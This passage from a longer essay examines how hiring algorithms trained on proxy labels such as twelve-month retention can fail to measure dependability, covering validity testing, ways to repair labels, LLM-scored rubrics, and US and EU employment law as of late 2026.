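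A crude criterion can still be a starting point. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Later they trusted thermometers over their sense of touch, because the readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. An employer could likewise begin with incomplete attendance logs and improve on them.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added the requirement that a measure should not only agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) but also avoid capturing constructs it isn't meant to measure (discriminant validity). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* applies this requirement to predictive systems. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose a centre measures dependability and friendliness, each by a supervisor's rating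 and by records, with an attendance log as the record for dependability. If the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.6, but the dependability rating correlates with the attendance log at only 0.2, the ratings probably reflect how much the supervisor likes someone more than they reflect either trait. The two methods also have to be different enough. Retention at eleven months correlates almost perfectly with retention at twelve, but the two measures are nearly the same, so the correlation is not evidence that either one measures dependability.

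In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to algorithms. One of their examples is the "value-added" models that American school districts use to infer how good a teacher is from changes in pupils' test scores. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so the measure was inconsistent. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents, which is a failure of convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between measures can mislead. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, would probably agree well with other scores that use arrests to stand for crimes, but only because they share the same fault.

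Jacobs and Wallach hold that validity is always a matter of degree. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### What the call centre could check

Five of the kinds of evidence Jacobs and Wallach distinguish are most useful for testing a retention label. The third and fourth columns apply them to the call centre.

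| Evidence | Question | Data needed | Result that would count against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the label cover what matters in dependability? | A written definition that supervisors and agents accept | Punctuality or honesty could change without changing the label |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of dependability? | Attendance logs and checks of call notes for the same agents | It correlates weakly with both, though they correlate well with each other |
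| Discriminant | Does it reflect something else? | Commutes, pay, shift patterns, local vacancies | It follows the commute more closely than attendance |
| Predictive | Does it go with relevant behaviour that played no part in the label? | Voucher counts and promised call-backs from the first three months | Agents who later stayed had kept no more promises than those who left |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Records of who is hired and rejected, and of dismissals before and after | Dependable applicants with long journeys stop being hired |

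The content check can be done in a meeting, without statistics, and twelve-month retention does badly on it. The convergent check uses records that many centres already keep. With 400 agents, a centre could estimate a correlation of about 0.25 to within roughly 0.1, which is enough to tell a weak link from a strong one. Published results on quitting, absence and lateness suggest that the centre would find a weak link.

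Someone who leaves after a month has had fewer chances to miss a shift than someone who stays a year. A fair comparison therefore uses the same early period for everyone, such as the first three months, and counts absences per scheduled shift. This comparison still excludes people who left in the first few weeks and everyone the centre never hired.

The discriminant check is harder to interpret. A bad bus route might cause both missed shifts and resignations, so commute and retention would be somewhat correlated even if retention were a good measure. The centre has to decide how much correlation is too much.

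### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* offers a rule for this decision. The user names one or more outcomes that the score may reasonably predict, called permissible proxies, and one that it should not, called the impermissible proxy. At the call centre, good attendance could be permissible and a short commute impermissible. The test then works like this:

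1. Assume that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one. This is the null hypothesis, and the data have to overturn it.
2. On records set aside for the purpose, convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately. The method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve from score to outcome.
3. For every other person, calculate how wrong each probability was. One common measure, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what really happened.
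4. Compare the losses across people and see whether the impermissible outcome's are larger by more than chance would explain.

If an agent's score implies a 70 percent chance of good attendance and an 80 percent chance of a short commute, and the agent turns out to have both, the losses are 0.36 for attendance and 0.22 for the commute. The score therefore predicted this agent's commute better, by about 0.13. When there is one permissible outcome, the test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size, gives each rank the sign of its difference and adds up the signed ranks.

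When there are several permissible outcomes, the test ranks each person's losses, from 1 for the best-predicted outcome upwards, and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across people. With three permissible outcomes and no real difference in how well the outcomes are predicted, the average should be about 2.5. To estimate how much this average could vary by chance, the test shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes many times and recalculates it. The score passes if the original average is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. Failing doesn't show that a score is invalid, because the sample may be too small.

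The main demonstration uses records of American law students. A model predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using an admissions test and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible outcomes were gender and race. The model easily passed the test for gender but failed it for race, because race was predicted better than any of the three permissible outcomes for 91 percent of students. A second model, built so that an opposing program would struggle to recover race from its inputs, also failed.

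The race result is less clear than it looks because 93 percent of students in these data are white. A model with no information about individual students could give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white, and its loss would be only 0.07 for each white student. For first-year grades, which split students in half, the same approach would give a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for 93 percent of students, even if the scores carried no information about race. The paper presents calibrating each outcome separately as a guard against differences in base rates, but calibration can't remove the difference here.

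Another result in the paper does support its conclusion about the first model. On the standard measure of ranking ability, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, the model scored 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on. The second model's failure may be largely due to the imbalance in the data.

The paper also applies the test to COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The score failed against being under 25, and failed narrowly against race, with a p-value of 0.0255 where the test required 0.025. The age result here has the same problem as the race result in the law-school data, since only a third of defendants in the highest-scoring tenth were under 25. The ranking measure is almost the same for re-arrest (0.70) and for being under 25 (0.69). Passing would not have proved much either, because re-arrest is a doubtful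 measure of crime.

A call centre can avoid the base-rate problem by splitting every outcome at its median, so that half the agents count as living nearby and half as having good attendance. In the earlier pool of 400 applicants with short and long commutes, where half had each trait, the retention model that used the commute would rank people perfectly by commute (1.0) and less well by dependability (0.75). The model without the commute would score 0.5 for commute and 1.0 for dependability. The first model should fail the test and the second should pass, even though both were trained on the same label. The test evaluates one model's scores, so an employer has to repeat it for each new model.

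After a failed test, the paper recommends collecting more data if the sample was small, then reconsidering what the model is supposed to predict. It warns against adjusting features and outcomes until something passes. Anyone who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes also needs a stricter threshold for each test, since one may pass by luck.

### A closer label, or several

The obvious fix is to predict something closer to the quality the label is meant to measure. The best evidence that this can work comes from the hospital algorithm, where changing the label but not the features removed most of the excess illness among Black patients.

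Unexcused absence is a good candidate label for dependability, because missing a shift without telling anyone lets people down in a way that resigning with a month's notice does not. But the label leaves out care and honesty, and it depends on the supervisor's judgment. A sympathetic supervisor may excuse a parent who stays home with a sick child, while a strict one records the same kind of absence as an offence. In the French supermarket study, minority cashiers were absent more often on days with biased managers, which is a reason to check absences by manager before using them.

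Absences are also rare, which makes the label noisy. Suppose one agent misses 2 percent of shifts over the long run and another misses 4 percent. Over 60 shifts, the more dependable agent will have the worse record about one time in six. Over 240 shifts, the chance falls to about one in 13, but waiting that long brings back the problem of agents leaving in the meantime.

Combining several labels reduces noise because unrelated errors partly cancel. If three labels each correlate at 0.5 with dependability and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates at 0.71. If the errors correlate with one another at 0.5, perhaps because an unreliable bus affects all three labels, the average reaches only 0.58, and adding more labels of the same kind would not raise it much above 0.63. An employer therefore gains more from a second label with different faults than from five with the same ones.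 Attendance and checks of call notes would be a better pair than attendance and lateness, because an unreliable bus affects both attendance and lateness but not the quality of the notes.

Someone also has to choose the weights, because no formula can determine them. The committee on which Cronbach and Meehl served thought it was usually unjustified to treat any single measure or composite as *the* criterion.

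### Measuring the quality in a sample

A centre could measure dependability carefully for a few people instead of replacing the label for everyone. It might choose 200 new agents at random and have two trained assessors, who don't know the agents' scores, review each agent's attendance, call recordings and promised call-backs during the first three months. Starting at hiring matters because a sample of current staff would leave out agents who had already left.

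At five hours per agent, this takes 1,000 hours of assessors' time. The sample is too small to train a detailed model but large enough to reveal a serious fault in the label. Suppose 45 of the 50 dependable agents with short commutes stay the year, but only 25 of the 50 with long commutes do. The difference is 40 percentage points, and allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 24 and 56. The centre would then know that its label penalises dependable people who live far away.

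In the diabetes study, Mikhaeil and colleagues could check the label against blood tests. An assessor's view of dependability is much less certain than a blood test. If two assessors disagree about half the agents, that suggests the centre hasn't yet decided what it means by "dependability".

### Dropping a feature or modelling the error

The easiest repair is to remove a feature tied to the label's error, such as the commute, because this needs no new data. But builders who know enough about the error to pick the right feature can often do better by keeping that feature and correcting for the error.

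A simple correction turns round the earlier formula for wrong labels. If *w* is the share of undependable people who stay and *m* the share of dependable people who leave, then

share who are dependable = (share who stay − *w*) / (1 − *m* − *w*).

In the commute example, *w* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.1 for short commutes, while *w* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.5 for long ones. If the model gives a nearby applicant a 69 percent chance of staying and a distant applicant a 38 percent chance, the formula gives the nearby applicant a 30 percent chance of being dependable and the distant one a 60 percent chance, which reverses their order.

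The answer depends heavily on *w* and *m*, which payroll records don't show. If 30 percent of undependable people with long commutes stay, instead of 20 percent, the distant applicant's chance of being dependable falls from 60 to 40 percent.

Mikhaeil and colleagues use hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat the true outcome as unknown and estimate it together with the process that produced the label. The model's builders express their beliefs about that process as a prior, a range of plausible values. In the diabetes example, each person has a hidden severity, and a doctor diagnoses the disease once severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. The researchers set the thresholds from published rates of undiagnosed diabetes among people with and without insurance, and assumed that no healthy person gets a diagnosis.

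The corrected predictions came close to the real rates of diabetes in both groups. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 percent, but there was little left to gain, since a model trained on the blood tests themselves reached 86.1 percent. More importantly, the model no longer underestimated diabetes among the uninsured so badly.

In a simulation of crime and arrests, they also gave the model wrong assumptions. Its predictions got worse, and a wrong assumption about how neighbourhood relates to crime brought back the systematic errors between neighbourhoods. They recommend trying a range of assumptions when nobody knows the right one. If the top 300 applicants change completely between two plausible values of *w*, the payroll data can't support the decision. This repair also requires the model to use the feature behind the error, which is awkward when it is a feature such as race or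 sex.

### Rubrics in place of raw text

Models increasingly receive job applications as text. Builders often convert CVs and letters into embeddings, long lists of numbers in which similar texts get similar numbers. Nobody chooses what the numbers represent, and they can contain information that the builders meant to leave out.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested an alternative on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 specific measures for judging an application, covering coursework, grades, work experience and references. OpenAI's GPT-5 models then scored every application on each measure, and a simple statistical model learned from those scores instead of from the embeddings.

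The researchers tested how well each method works with a biased label by adding bias to real admissions scores. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points, which the researchers treated as the truth. They then raised men's points by an average of *b* and lowered women's by the same amount, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered points and "admitted" the top 20 percent.

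With ordinary embeddings, the share of women admitted fell almost to zero at the largest bonus, and the true quality of the class fell with it. The researchers had left gender out of the features, but a model could recover it from the embeddings almost perfectly. They also made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and derived a formula for the average difference in predicted points:

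difference = difference with unaltered points + 2*b* × 0.91.

The 0.91 is how much the changed cues shift the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If it were zero, the bonus would not affect the predictions. At *b* = 2.5, the second term is about 4.6 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17.

| Features | How well they reveal gender (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
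| Embeddings of the full text | 0.996 |
| Embeddings after removing names, pronouns and other cues | 0.81 |
| The 396 rubric measures | 0.62 |

Models using the rubric showed almost no difference between the male and female versions at any size of bonus, and they admitted the best and most gender-balanced classes of all the methods compared. Removing gender cues from the text wasn't enough, because the remaining wording still revealed gender. Forcing the embeddings to be unrelated to gender pushed the class towards the same mix as the applicants, even if one group was better qualified. Averaging each applicant's male and female scores removed the difference between the versions but admitted far fewer women than the rubric did.

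Adding the embeddings to the rubric measures improved predictions of the biased points but worsened predictions of the true points. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this can happen.

The experiment favors the rubric in two ways. First, the officers whose points served as the truth work for the same admissions office that helped write the measures, so it isn't surprising that the measures predict those points well. Second, the injected bias depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. When Isley and colleagues instead gave the bonus to people with degrees in economics, business or engineering, the quality of the class selected with the rubric fell as the bonus grew, because the rubric records degree subjects.

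The same thing could happen in a call centre whose rubric includes "has looked after a relative" as evidence of responsibility. If carers tend to leave sooner because the shifts are rigid, a model trained on retention will give this item a negative weight. A rubric can keep irrelevant features out, but the label still determines the weights of the rest. A rubric also takes a lot of work. The researchers sat in on committee discussions, watched officers evaluate applications and checked the language models' scores by hand.

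### Asking a language model who is reliable

An employer could skip the training data and ask a language model to rate each applicant's reliability from 1 to 10 based on their CV. That rating may still be a proxy for reliability, even though nobody has chosen a payroll column as the label.

Using a language model to rate employees does avoid some errors. A model that has never seen the centre's records can't have learned its bus routes or the year it closed the night shift. But language models are still trained on targets, first from enormous amounts of text and then from people's judgements of their answers. Nobody picked these targets to measure dependability at work, and the employer can't inspect them. There is also no written target that people could object to.

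The rating may also end up measuring retention again. A typical CV lists employers and dates but not missed shifts, so it gives a model little evidence of reliability except how long each job lasted. An employer can check this by changing a ten-month job to a two-year one in copies of 200 CVs and comparing the ratings with those of the originals. If the ratings rise by two points on average, the model is largely scoring length of stay. The same method works for a career break or a distant address, and is similar to how Isley and colleagues compared male and female versions of an application.

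*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, and separates the consistency of their scores from their validity. A model that gives the same CV a 7 every time has shown only consistency, which is easier to check. To check validity, the employer still needs to compare the ratings with attendance or with the careful sample of 200, the same data it would need for an ordinary model.

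A label is easier to test when it answers a narrow question. Someone can answer "Does a referee describe this person keeping a commitment?" by reading the letter. The admissions experiment used language models for this kind of question, and people could check the results. An overall reliability rating is harder to check because it combines many such judgements using unstated weights.

### Who should have to show that the label works

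Some critics think repairing labels one at a time misses a more general problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use "predictive optimization" to mean systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and make decisions about them on that basis. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight that seemed especially consequential, covering bail, child protection, hiring, dropping out of college, credit, suicide, medical care and life insurance.

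The study checks eight systems for seven flaws, one of which is a mismatch between target and construct. It reports concrete evidence of this mismatch in three systems and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other five. One of the eight is HireVue's hiring system, whose targets have included one-year retention for flight attendants. Because the cases were chosen for their importance and documentation, the study can't show how common the flaw is among all predictive systems, but it does show that the flaw occurs in very different fields.

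Social scientists often use proxies, but a proxy that is good enough for their research may not be good enough for hiring. A researcher comparing two regions can tolerate many errors about individuals because only the averages matter. A hiring system makes a decision about each person, so being right on average does not help an applicant it misjudges.

This flaw and the other six, which include weak predictions and the lack of any real way to challenge a decision, lead Wang and colleagues to conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. They argue that critics shouldn't have to prove harm each time. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they instead write that these concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". They hold private firms to a lower standard than governments, and also apply a lower standard to decisions where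 people can go elsewhere, as job applicants usually can.

An employer who gives up the model must still choose somehow, and the other methods also rely on proxies. A recruiter's impression is a proxy, and so is a rule such as "no more than two jobs in the past three years", which judges applicants on retention without a statistical model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper whose many contributors include all four critics, recommends comparing a predictive system with the rules or personal discretion it would replace. It gives the example of New Jersey, where pretrial detention has fallen by 67 percent since the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment for bail in 2017. However, other reforms often accompany such tools and make their effect hard to isolate.

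Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and they suggest some alternatives that might not be worse. One is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The standard is also a proxy, but it isn't used to rank the people who meet it. In the pool of 400 applicants, a plain lottery would have done as well as the retention model that used commutes, without turning away everyone who lived far from the office.

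The reply works against anyone who would ban retention models because they use a proxy, but it doesn't affect the argument about who should have to justify them. The employer has the attendance logs and the reasons for leaving, and can assess a sample of new agents. A rejected applicant knows only that they were rejected, so they couldn't run any of these tests.

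## What the law asks of the outcome being predicted

In the United States, a rejected applicant who wants to sue an employer over a poorly chosen label usually has to connect the choice to discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended this ban to rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group much more than others. Duke Power had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

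Lawyers call this disparate impact, and federal agencies call it adverse impact. Since Congress amended the law in 1991, a case has had three steps, which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The applicant shows that a particular hiring practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
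3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### Selection rates come first

The first step concerns who gets hired, regardless of what the model predicts. Four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for this step in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination. Under this "four-fifths rule", the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

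The earlier example had 400 applicants for 200 call-centre jobs, half with short commutes and half with long ones. Suppose 100 of the applicants belong to a minority group, and only 30 of those 100 live nearby. The retention model that uses the commute selects everyone who lives nearby, so it selects 30 of the 100 minority applicants and 170 of the other 300. Those selection rates are 30 and 57 percent, a ratio of 0.53. The model without the commute selects everyone who is dependable. If half of the minority applicants and half of the others are dependable, the ratio is 1.

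Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. Software developers often treat it as one, but courts mostly ask whether the difference between groups' selection rates is too large to be chance. A ratio of selection rates below four fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of discrimination.

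Suppose two firms each hired 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for men instead. Even the larger firm's gap is weak evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

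The rule is also stricter with selective employers. An employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails it, while one that hires 90 percent and 73 percent passes. Yet hiring Black applicants at the white rate would have given jobs to five more of every thousand Black applicants at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

The more important objection for a proxy label is that comparing selection rates doesn't test whether the predictions are right. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who remove features and rebuild a model until the rates are close enough. A call centre could do this without asking whether retention was what it wanted to predict. The Guidelines don't require a validity study where there is no adverse impact, so the centre might never have to ask. The foremen who hired whoever caught an apple wouldn't have needed a validity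 study either, provided that every group caught equally well.

### The rule on length of service

If the applicant does show a disparate impact, the label matters. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that a court should first decide whether the trait an employer seeks is related to the job, regardless of how the employer predicts it. Whether the model predicts that trait accurately enough matters only after that. Courts have disagreed about how close the relationship to the job must be, but a predictive test doesn't have to be perfect.

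The Guidelines describe the kinds of validity evidence an employer can supply, two of which suit a predictive model. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict an important outcome at work, and a construct study shows that they measure a trait the job needs. Either study normally begins with a job analysis, a detailed statement of what people in the job have to do.

Section 14B(3) allows an employer to use some criteria without a full job analysis if it can show "the importance of the criteria to the particular employment context". Its examples are "production rate, error rate, tardiness, absenteeism, and length of service". So the call centre may use retention as its criterion without a full analysis of the agent's job.

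The exception covers only the job analysis, so the centre still has to show that length of service matters in that job. The cut-off could also be hard to defend. Xerox's training costs were a good reason to care about the first six months, but they don't justify counting someone who leaves in month eleven as a failure.

The centre must also show that its scores predict who stays. The Guidelines generally accept a relationship that chance would produce no more than one time in twenty. With 2,000 past agents, a correlation of 0.044 would meet that standard. The agencies therefore reserve "close review" for a low correlation found in a large sample and accompanied by a large adverse impact. They also look closely at an employer that relies on one instrument related to only one of many job duties, which might include a centre that hired on its retention score alone.

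Other provisions address faults in the label itself:

- Employers need to examine every criterion for influences that would unfairly alter one group's results. The agencies are particularly concerned when groups differ significantly on the criterion, as they would if bus routes made one group leave sooner.
- Employers should keep test scores out of any judgement of employees that later serves as a criterion. A supervisor who sees a low "reliability score" and then dismisses the agent has broken this separation.
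- The people in the study should, as far as feasible, resemble the applicants normally available. A file that includes long-commute agents only if they had a strong referral doesn't meet this standard.

The Guidelines also call for a fairness study in some cases, but a biased label can let an unfair model pass. They define unfairness as one group getting lower scores without a matching difference in job performance. If the centre measures performance by retention, and minority agents leave sooner because they live further away, their lower scores will match their shorter stays and the model will look fair. A study that measured performance by dependability could find it unfair, but would need a record of dependability.

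Lateness and absence are on the same list as length of service, so an employer who wants dependable people can use attendance as the criterion with no more paperwork than length of service requires.

### What changes when the employer claims to measure reliability

An employer that says its score measures reliability is claiming to measure a construct, and section 14D requires much more of it. The employer needs a job analysis that identifies the important behaviours and the construct believed to underlie them. It must name and define that construct clearly enough to distinguish it from others. It also needs evidence that the score is related to reliability and that reliability is related to important behaviour on the job. The EEOC and the other agencies warned in 1978 that this would be an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies.

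| | "We predict retention" | "We predict reliability" |
|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | Not needed in full if length of service is shown to matter in this job | Needed, to show which behaviours depend on reliability |
| Definition | Still employed on a set date | A written definition that separates reliability from other traits |
| Evidence about the score | It predicts who stays | It measures reliability, and reliability predicts important behaviour |
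| What payroll records can show | Whether the score predicts staying, but not why staying matters or whether the label is biased | Very little about either connection |

The employer can't avoid this work by arguing that the questions look sensible. Under the Guidelines, an employer can't use content validity, which rests on the resemblance between a test and the job, to justify a test of traits such as personality or judgement.

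Calling the score "reliability" is not evidence that it is valid. Section 9A rules out "assumptions of validity based on a procedure's name or descriptive labels", along with promotional literature and testimonials.

An employer might defend the score in court as a forecast of retention while its recruiters read it as a measure of character. The Guidelines refer to validating a procedure "for each such purpose for which it is to be used". On that principle, a study showing that high scorers stay longer could support using the score to reduce turnover, but not to decide which agents may handle gift vouchers alone.

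### Accurate models with unequal effects

Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "too good" and those that are "not good enough". A "too good" model accurately predicts a quality that the employer legitimately wants but that is unevenly distributed between groups. Their example is the commuting distance that Evolv left out. They think such a model may well be valid under the Guidelines despite its unequal effects, because validation tests whether predictions are accurate and job-related. The remaining dispute is whether the predicted trait matters enough to the job.

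Whether a retention model counts as accurate or faulty depends on what the employer wants it for. The model that uses the commute accurately forecasts who will stay, but it is a faulty measure of dependability. An employer therefore has a legal reason to describe its aim as retention, and that description is also more honest if the employer has tested only retention.

An employer using a faulty model should in theory lose at the third step, since the obvious alternative is to repair the model. Barocas and Selbst doubt that this argument will often succeed. The usual validity tests won't reveal a biased label. An applicant may see the unequal results but be unable to find their cause. And an employer using packaged software can say that it is unable to repair the model and so hasn't refused to. Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed at this step.

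The pool of 400 shows how much the third step depends on the label. The alternative, leaving out the commute, would raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.53 to 1. It would lower the number of the 200 hires who stay a year from 150 to 140, but raise the number who are dependable from 100 to 200.

If the employer's stated aim is reliability, the alternative is better in every respect, so the employer has no good reason to refuse it. If the aim is retention, the alternative loses ten more agents a year. Under the Guidelines, an employer should use the less harmful of two procedures when they are "substantially equally valid", and a court might accept that 140 is close enough to 150. If the alternative has to work exactly as well, the employer can keep using the commute.

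### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government now favours that stricter reading. Executive Order 14281 directs the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims and to drop pending lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional.

The Office argues that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, and that employers who risk liability for that alone will hire according to race to avoid it, which the Constitution doesn't allow the government to encourage. The Office therefore reads Title VII as a way of exposing practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. The applicant must prove that the practice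 itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer just as well, including on cost.

A retention model would easily meet that standard because reducing turnover is plainly a valid purpose. A "reliability" model trained on retention probably would too, since the connection only has to be plausible. The opinion also criticizes the duty to validate, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study and 25 for a construct study. Many employers would find that much documentation burdensome, but without a validation study, people outside a company may never learn that its label misses the quality it is supposed to measure.

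The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination and the employer still lost. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports in its title that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. Such opinions guide federal agencies, but they don't bind courts or change a statute, and rejected applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

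The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office issued its opinion in June. The EEOC has since proposed to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had yet appeared. The Guidelines still seem to be in force in early December, though perhaps not for long. Employers can check the Federal Register for a final rule.

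If the EEOC rescinded the Guidelines, that wouldn't change how other agencies apply them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, but NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical impact on private employers as limited.

In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Its 2023 guidance on adverse impact from hiring algorithms is no longer on its website, though the National Law Review points out that Title VII still applies to those tools. Experts advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact and validating their tests (quoted in Maurer, 2026, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*). That seems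 sensible, because a court may not accept the government's new reading of the law.

### Workday and California

A private lawsuit could make companies that build hiring software legally responsible for their choices. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its system and that every employer had rejected him. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

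In July 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

If a vendor can be liable as an agent, the company that knows how the model works, and may have chosen its label, has to defend the model. This partly answers Barocas and Selbst's worry that employers can't repair packaged software. The age claim also falls outside the dispute over the Guidelines, which don't cover age discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion.

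California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related data for four years, including data used to develop or customise a tool for them. For the call centre, that would include the payroll column that supplied the labels, so an applicant's lawyers could find out what the "reliability score" predicts. A court may also consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. The regulations define a "proxy" as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, so the term refers to a proxy feature, such as a home address, rather than a proxy label.

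### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The duties for this software were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

From then on, the company that provides a system will have to document its main design choices, including what the system is designed to optimise. It will also have to state its assumptions about what the training data measure and represent, and examine the data for possible bias. The provider of a tool sold as a measure of reliability would have to explain why "still employed after twelve months" represents reliability. This duty applies even if no one has first shown unequal selection rates, unlike the American duty to validate.

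Employers that use these systems will also have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell applicants that they are using it. Applicants significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

The Act doesn't set a minimum for how well a label must match the quality it stands for. A provider could document a weak argument for using retention as the label and still sell the tool, at least until a regulator objected. Most applicants won't see the technical file, which the provider keeps for the authorities. Until the new duties begin, applicants have to rely mainly on existing European law on data protection and discrimination. Discrimination law forbids employers to use a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is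 an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A call centre could probably defend reducing turnover as a legitimate aim, but it would still have to show that it needed to score applicants on predicted retention to achieve it.
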